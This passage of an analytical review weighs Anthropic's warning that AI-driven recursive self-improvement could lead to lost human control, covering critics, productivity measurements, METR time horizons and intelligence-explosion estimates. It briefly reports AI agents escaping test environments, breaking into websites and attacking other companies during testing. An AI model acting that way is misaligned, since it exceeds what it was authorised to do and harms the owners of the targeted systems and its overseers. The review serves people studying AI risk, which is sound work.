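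Warnings can also bring regulation that a company doesn't want, and a company that keeps telling governments its products are dangerous should expect that one of them may act. The Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 eight days after the essay. Fudan's researchers joked that the administration had perhaps read the essay closely. There is no evidence that it had, and the order cited national security.

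None of this settles whether the warning is true, since a company can benefit from a warning that is correct. Motive matters most where readers have to take Anthropic's word, as with its staff survey and its records of how much code Claude writes. It matters much less for the argument that companies can't pause together without a way to check on each other, which readers can judge without trusting Anthropic.

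The critics have interests too, though that doesn't make them wrong either. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo pointed out when he alleged regulatory capture, and Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor.

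## The case that the warning is overstated

Anthropic's warning, even if sincere, is right only if four things are true: AI already speeds up AI development a great deal, the speed-up will continue, it could end with people losing control, and extra time would help. Few sceptics reject all four, and they disagree about which one is false.

### Faster coding under human direction

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa disputes the size of the speed-up. He told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code shows a helpful technology but not "a great leap". He expected AI to keep progressing and said of the pace, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." He saw no real cause for concern either way.

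The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a fuller version of the argument in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He called the June essay "to some degree" a bait and switch, because Anthropic warned about losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". Marcus thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a person can do without supervision, will require new ideas, not just better-optimised code. But he called the progress real, and wrote that the essay's argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration.

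Favaro and Clark said openly that people still choose the goals and that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, so "bait and switch" is a little unfair. But they did move from things they had measured to a future they could not measure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* pointed out more specifically that Anthropic never separated the improvement due to AI's help from that due to more compute, more data and human-led research. An engineer could merge eight times as much code and still produce roughly the same model they would have built without AI's help.

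Some of the people alarmed by the essay have made mistakes that help the sceptics. Anthropic had tested how much Claude could speed up a small piece of training code, but Goldstein, who thinks Anthropic understated the danger, wrote that Claude could now run its own operating code 52 times faster than 11 months earlier. Goldstein also expected the time between innovations to shrink from months to "literally seconds", without accounting for how long a training run takes.

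A rough version of the missing breakdown came in November, in a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. It also notes that METR stressed its uncertainty and that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. If the estimate is even roughly right, Giansiracusa's "maybe" is out of date, because progress did speed up and AI was the main reason. That doesn't settle whether AI will go on to build its own successors.

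Marcus's phrase about human control also looks less accurate now. It was about right for coding at Anthropic, which he was describing, but Moody (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which AI agents got out of their test environments and did things nobody had authorised, including breaking into websites.

Marcus added that the recent gains came from conventional software tools wrapped around the models, and that pure deep learning, the method behind the models, had "largely hit a wall". He may be right about where the gains came from, but a system that designed its successors with the help of conventional tools would be just as hard to control.

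### "What if we're wrong?"

Under the heading "What if we're wrong?", Anthropic grants that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could ever produce the judgement to choose what is worth working on. Favaro and Clark then give two replies.

Favaro and Clark argue that AI can speed up research enormously without having breakthrough ideas, because breakthroughs are rare and most progress is routine trial and error. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and say that AI is taking over the perspiration. They estimate that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so if people only have to do that, each researcher can direct far more research.

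The other reply is that AI models may develop judgement too. They used to be bad at explaining jokes, solving riddles and working out what people think, and then got good at all three. Favaro and Clark suggest that "research taste" could improve in the same way.

Favaro and Clark say the first reply alone implies "compounding acceleration", but that claim is too strong. Suppose that setting the direction is 5% of the work and that AI does the other 95% instantly. Research then goes 20 times as fast, and stays at that speed until people get quicker at their 5% or hand some of it over. That would be alarming enough, but it is a ceiling. Favaro and Clark make the same point later in the essay when they cite Amdahl's law. For the acceleration to keep compounding past that ceiling, AI has to acquire judgement as well.

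In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a top conference.

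They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But they dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly judged their drafts not good enough, the agents responded with caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tried on one question, failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

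This counts against Anthropic's first reply. The agents failed to notice when a line of work was unproductive, which is a different problem from lacking an idea as big as the Transformer. The process of "see what breaks, fix it and try again" constantly requires that kind of judgement. Favaro and Clark do list spotting dead ends among the things people are still better at, but they leave this everyday judgement out when they divide research into rare breakthroughs and routine labour.

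Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their test has limits. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Some team members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the result describes the summer of 2026 and may already be out of date.

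Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising a well-defined score. In one of Anthropic's trials, Claude agents easily beat two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. If most of the work of building the next model is like that, poor judgement will hold the agents back much less than it did in the conference papers.

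### A fashionable label

Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, posted on Bluesky that the big AI companies were all jumping on the recursive self-improvement "hype train", as Scientific American reported. His one-sentence post offers little argument, but there is a decent argument for his view.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. In its essay, Anthropic defines it as AI building its successor without human direction. Marcus, for the purposes of his post, uses it to mean a useful coding tool that people can exploit, and marks it "achieved". OpenAI has used it in both senses. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Claude and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to, which is a fair question while people choose the goals and one model's work goes into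 building a different model.

Meanwhile, the label "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) has spread. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab", and the technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest huge early funding rounds had gone to startups focused on RSI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Strictly speaking, Riedl denies none of the four claims Anthropic's argument depends on. But a vague term makes it easy to confuse the first claim with the second, and so to treat evidence of faster coding as evidence that AI will soon build itself. Favaro and Clark mostly avoided this confusion by defining the term, but their readers have been less careful.

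Other researchers deny that the speed-up will continue at the pace Anthropic expects. In the same article, Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, predicts "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the company Mechanize, points to shortages of data and compute. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay that predates Anthropic's, accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs but argues that this won't produce a "fast takeoff", a sudden, runaway increase in AI's abilities. Events since June haven't settled these forecasts, though the faster progress Amodei described in September counts somewhat against them.

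### Past alarms and the harm a pause could do

The Internet Governance Project, which has worked on global digital policy for two decades, pointed out in June that three years had passed since the Future of Life Institute's letter and "humans are still around". It wrote that most "AI doomers" had retreated to predicting the end of human jobs, and that unemployment was only 4.3%.

Here IGP is denying the loss of control, or at least saying that the people who predict it have lost their credibility. Its evidence is weak. The 2023 letter gave no date for a catastrophe, so three years without one don't refute it. Also, people can check a forecast of human extinction only if it hasn't yet come true. The unemployment rate is irrelevant because Favaro and Clark made no forecast about jobs.

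However, people do pay less attention to warnings that are often repeated. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one episode a year since 2023 in which safety fears took over public debate. The most recent, in September, followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack had actually happened, but Coxon was making a prediction, that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Because Coxon said only "could", the prediction will be hard to prove wrong even after the decade ends.

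IGP has a better argument against the pause itself, which is in effect that the extra time wouldn't justify what a pause requires. It argues that every government and computer firm would have to comply, each would gain by cheating, and nobody could force a large country to stop. A pause that did work would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing and communications worldwide. IGP met a similar problem when it promoted a neutral international body to work out who was behind cyberattacks. It found that knowing what to build was much easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

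Part of this argument does not apply to Anthropic's proposal, which would bind developers at or near the frontier and leave most of the computer industry alone. But IGP's point about commitment applies to any number of participants, and better verification would not necessarily solve that problem.

Giansiracusa's "zero chance" prediction was wrong if applied to any slowdown, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training and even Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call in September. But nobody has come close to arranging the joint, verified pause in the June essay, so the prediction has held up for that kind of pause.

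IGP also feared that talk of dangerous AI would give national security agencies more control over the technology. It noted that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. This concern has held up better than anything else IGP wrote in June, since the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's two newest models came within days.

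DeepLearning.AI argues in *RSI Is the New AGI* that a pause is a bad idea because it would delay the benefits of AI. The company supports regulating dangerous applications but wants the technology to improve as quickly as possible. That position makes sense if the danger lies in what people do with a finished model, but Favaro and Clark also worry about what could happen while a company is still building one.

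### How slowly AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who both worked on the test with the conference papers, have made the most developed case for calm. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. The word "normal" can mislead, so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

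*AI as Normal Technology* bases its argument on how inventions reach people. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into stages. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Early adopters then use the product to make simple apps, and everyone else adapts later. A lab can greatly speed up the first stage without speeding up the others much. According to a summary of the paper, what people use AI for in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what it can do, because institutions and regulators set the pace.

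On this view, society doesn't need a pause because slow adoption already gives it time. Consistent with this, Marcus highlighted a study in October that still found it "very difficult" to identify measurable financial impacts from spending on AI.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. Favaro and Clark write that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. More intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades of use or bring an election forward. For most people, they say, such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change.

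Both sides think institutions are slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a buffer and Anthropic sees it as the reason institutions will fall behind. Who is right depends on whether harm has to spread through society the way benefits do. A hospital has to buy an AI product, approve it and train its staff before the product helps a single patient. But OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July while they were still in testing, before anyone had adopted them. Defenders do have to go through the slow process, as the patching backlog from Project Glasswing showed.

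In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it", and argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear for their jobs, but it doesn't address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control before anyone else has used it.

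Narayanan was still defending the framework in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). Nothing had triggered his exception by then, and Amodei said in November that AI could not yet build its successor without people. But the most serious part of Anthropic's warning is about what happens if AI can do that, the one case the framework was never meant to cover.

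## How much AI already speeds up AI development

AI already does part of the work of AI development. Most of the evidence on how much faster this makes it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI measuring their own work. The published speedups range from 52 times down to about 2 times, mostly because they apply to different things, from one small programming exercise to the progress of a company's whole line of models.

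### Claude's share of the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's codebase. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. If anything, the 80% figure is too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and automated tools rather than people wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

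But the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure how much of the work it does. Compilers, which translate an engineer's code into instructions for a chip, have written nearly all the world's machine code for decades, and nobody credits them with nearly all the programming. Claude does far more than a compiler, since it can choose the method as well as carry it out. Still, an engineer might spend a week working out why a training run keeps failing and then ask Claude for a ten-line fix, in which case Claude would write all the code after the engineer had done nearly all the work.

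Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's opening gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but the detailed passage uses 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude began working alone for longer. That timing is decent evidence that Claude caused the increase.

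It is much weaker evidence of how much more the engineers achieved, as Anthropic concedes. AI models can use more lines of code than a person would for the same job, and engineers now build things they would once have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were presumably worth having, but Claude didn't save Anthropic four years of work if nobody would have spent that long on them.

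The quality of Claude's code seems to be a smaller problem than it was. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude also reviews proposed changes before engineers merge them. When Anthropic ran this reviewer over its old code, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

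### What engineers think AI saves them

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce on the same kinds of projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

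People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on tasks from their own projects, as Willison describes. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38 to 39%. But the developers took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

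That result is now old, and METR has had trouble replacing it. It started a larger experiment in August 2025 but reported that the data were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a speed-up of 6% across the sample and 25% for the developer who gained the most. METR thinks developers were gaining more by early 2026, but it called its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

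The fourfold estimate could still be right, because Mythos Preview is far better than the tools of early 2025 and Anthropic's researchers have had a lot of practice with Claude. But the trial shows that people can feel faster while getting slower, so a survey of how fast they feel can't show whether the estimate is right. In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The March poll depends on the same kind of self-report.

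### Success rates and a 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code succeeds at tasks its staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days of work.

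Another copy of Claude grades each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. It may grade other copies of Claude leniently, and a session can count as a success because the engineer missed a mistake and so didn't correct it. Engineers also choose which tasks to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can move the rate in the short term. These problems affect the level of the success rate more than the trend. They could explain a rise of 50 points only if the grading had become much more lenient, or the tasks much easier, within six months.

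The 52-fold figure comes from an exercise that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

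The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, so Claude is very unlikely to make that code 52 times faster. Anthropic also doesn't say how much faster a person could make the exercise's code with a few more days. The exercise is more useful for comparing models, because the task stayed the same while the speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times. The task also suits AI very well because it has a fixed goal, an automatic score and quick feedback.

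### Two tests of research

Writing fast code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic also reported two results on research itself.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test that directly yet, but they can have a weak model train a strong one and see how much of its ability the strong model then shows.

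They score a method by how much it closes the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's supervision has closed half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. With the invented numbers, the humans' result would mean getting 64.6% of questions right, and the agents' would mean 79.4%. The agents worked in parallel, coming up with hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings with each other. They ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour.

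The comparison wasn't quite even, since two people working normal hours would put in only about 80 hours between them. But a company can run a hundred agents at once much more easily than it can hire a hundred researchers. The bigger problem is that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", the large ones that companies sell. A method can score very well on small models by exploiting a quirk that large models don't share. Plenty of human research also fails to carry over to large models, but a method that works only on small ones does little to speed up frontier development.

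The other test, of judgement, used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had done badly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models only the work before that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

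There were 129 of these moments. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, which makes the researcher easier to beat. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

A model with those two scores would beat researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly in more than about two-thirds of their decisions (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. This estimate is rough because real sessions also include many middling decisions that neither set covers.

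The check eases the worry that a Claude judge is biased toward Claude's suggestions, since a strongly biased judge would not have sided with the researcher four times out of five. A harder problem is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had the actual result of the researcher's choice but could only predict the result of the alternative. Still, a model that is often right when a researcher is lost would give a useful second opinion, as long as the researcher can tell when to ignore it.

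### Time horizons

The best-known measurement from outside the companies is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a skilled person takes to do each one. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes. METR publishes updated results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

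Anthropic's essay uses three Claude models to illustrate the recent four-month doubling in task length. In March 2024, Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks.

These examples show the trend slowing. From Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7, the horizon grew more than 22-fold, doubling every 2.7 months. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, it grew eightfold, doubling every four months.

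A likely reason is that some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 3.7's big jump crossed this easier range. The early part of the time-horizon chart is also a poor guide to how much progress each later doubling represents.

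The exact horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough to tell the best models apart, and that METR had to estimate how long a person would take on many of the longest ones. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a mistake in the model it uses to calculate horizons, which cut those of recent AI models by up to 20%.

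The growth rate of AI time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

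On 20 November, METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In June, Anthropic had predicted that AI could become able to finish tasks of several days this year, and by METR's measure it has.

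Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely explanation is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training a model to choose a good research direction is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether it chose well.

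### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, measures how much the company's researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its research staff put in. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

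These figures measure the inputs to research rather than its results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much running time yields 3.1 times as much science. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total running time as one that spends the night solving the problem. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

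Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers who were stuck on technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main help channels also fell. These declines suggest that agents are solving problems that used to take up a colleague's time. This evidence is more persuasive, though it doesn't provide an impressive speedup figure.

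OpenAI published the follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without any help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

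The gap between OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 76% does not show that Claude is better. Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI sorted them by how long they would take a person. Each company used its own AI to sort or mark the tasks. OpenAI's September analysis also left out sessions whose outcome was unclear.

On METR's tasks, the best models succeed half the time when the work would take a person about a week, while on OpenAI's own work, its agents' success rate falls below half for tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. It finds that the lengths people extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

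"Wrong" is a bit strong, because the charts measure something else. METR's software tasks have clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while a real request from a researcher may be vague, depend on things nobody wrote down and change halfway through. OpenAI's November figures also don't count a task as a success if a person stepped in even once, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its September analysis had needed someone to step in. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job a company can leave to an agent unsupervised. But agents doubled their success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so they are improving quickly on messy work too.

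### From faster tasks to faster progress

Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the work as a whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to eight, but the other 20 don't change, so the project now takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

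By the same calculation, the eightfold increase in code implies a much smaller overall speedup. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and that Claude now makes this half eight times faster. Their work as a whole becomes about 1.8 times faster (1/(0.5 + 0.0625)), even if every new line is as valuable as the old ones. For the staff's fourfold estimate to be right, Claude would have to speed up more than three-quarters of their work. That is believable for someone who writes and debugs software all day, but less so for someone who spends much of the day deciding what to try.

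Amdahl's law can understate the gain because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, when they actually do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. On the other hand, the calculations above count only people's time, and AI research also needs chips. A researcher who writes experiments four times as fast still has to wait for them to run. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April, when it announced Mythos Preview, that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even though its researchers had estimated only weeks earlier that AI had quadrupled their own output.

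### Twice the pace, with most of the evidence redacted

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the overall pace of AI development at Anthropic directly. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR compared the models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

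METR estimates that the overall pace of development has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI would be a useful tool at 1.3 times the earlier pace, but would already have transformed the company at 3 times.

This is the best published estimate because it is based on how good the models became, not on how busy people were. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI, but the cause is harder to establish than the speed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the scores also fit a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If the jump came from a larger kind of model and not from AI's help in building it, AI caused less of the speedup. A point on the index also may not represent the same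 amount of progress at the top as at the bottom. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) omits this caveat when reporting that Anthropic develops its AI systems twice as quickly as last year.

The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and had seen only its public version.

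Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying the details could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, especially for anyone who wants frontier AI to slow down, but it means the public has to trust METR's reading of data that Anthropic supplied. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The data support a large speed-up in writing code and running well-defined experiments, and a smaller one, very roughly twofold, in how fast Anthropic's models improve. They don't support treating the fourfold or eightfold figures as the speed-up in AI progress overall. There is no comparable outside estimate for OpenAI. None of these figures is enough on its own to show whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

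To check the estimate, outsiders would need to know how much computing power went into each model, since extra chips can produce the same rise in scores as extra help from AI. They would need records of how researchers divided their time before and after they had good agents. Without those records, nobody can apply Amdahl's law to a real company. Outsiders would also have to grade a sample of the sessions that Claude and OpenAI's classifier have graded, to find out how lenient the automated grading is.

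A controlled trial would be better still. METR's experiment ran into trouble because developers won't give up AI. A company could avoid this problem by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the other half, and having an outside evaluator compare what the teams got done. This would measure only the gain from one model to the next, and the teams would have to share the company's chips fairly. But Anthropic and OpenAI both release new models often enough to repeat the trial several times a year.

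## Whether automated research would keep accelerating and escape human control

Progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was, mostly because of AI, but that could be a one-off gain. The June essay's warning depends on two further claims, that each speed-up would lead to the next and that people could lose control along the way. Neither claim implies the other. Research could accelerate while people still understood the models and could correct them, and a company could lose control of a model that took years of ordinary work to build. But acceleration makes control harder because people have less time to check one model before the next arrives.

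### Why progress might feed on itself

Researchers usually study this question by imagining a company that has handed all its AI research to AI and gets no new chips. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the chips it has, and they improve the software further. But the easy improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last. If AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, progress keeps speeding up, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

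They describe the balance with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people do.

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the cumulative effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2), and the company can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. To double it again, they have to do twice as much work as last time, which takes about 0.87 times as long (2/2.3). In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long, so progress slows down.

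If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about three years with an *r* of 1.2 and about 15 years with an *r* of 0.7.

Mathematically, any constant *r* above 1 leads to infinite progress in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Software can't improve forever, so *r* would have to fall below 1 at some point, and the important question is how much progress would come before then.

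### Estimates of *r*

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Forethought. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started with 1.4, from image-recognition software, and doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raised it again to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to account for the lack of new chips, the easy discoveries that researchers make whenever hardware grows, and ideas getting harder to find.

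Davidson and Houlden admit that several of these adjustments are guesses. Their estimate of 1.2 would fall below 1 if either upward adjustment were left out, so it is weak evidence that an explosion would happen.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* separately for different kinds of AI. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues used chess programs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli collected the published figures and added a new one.

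| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Image recognition |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Image recognition, with adjustments |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the compute needed to run language models |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Chess programs |

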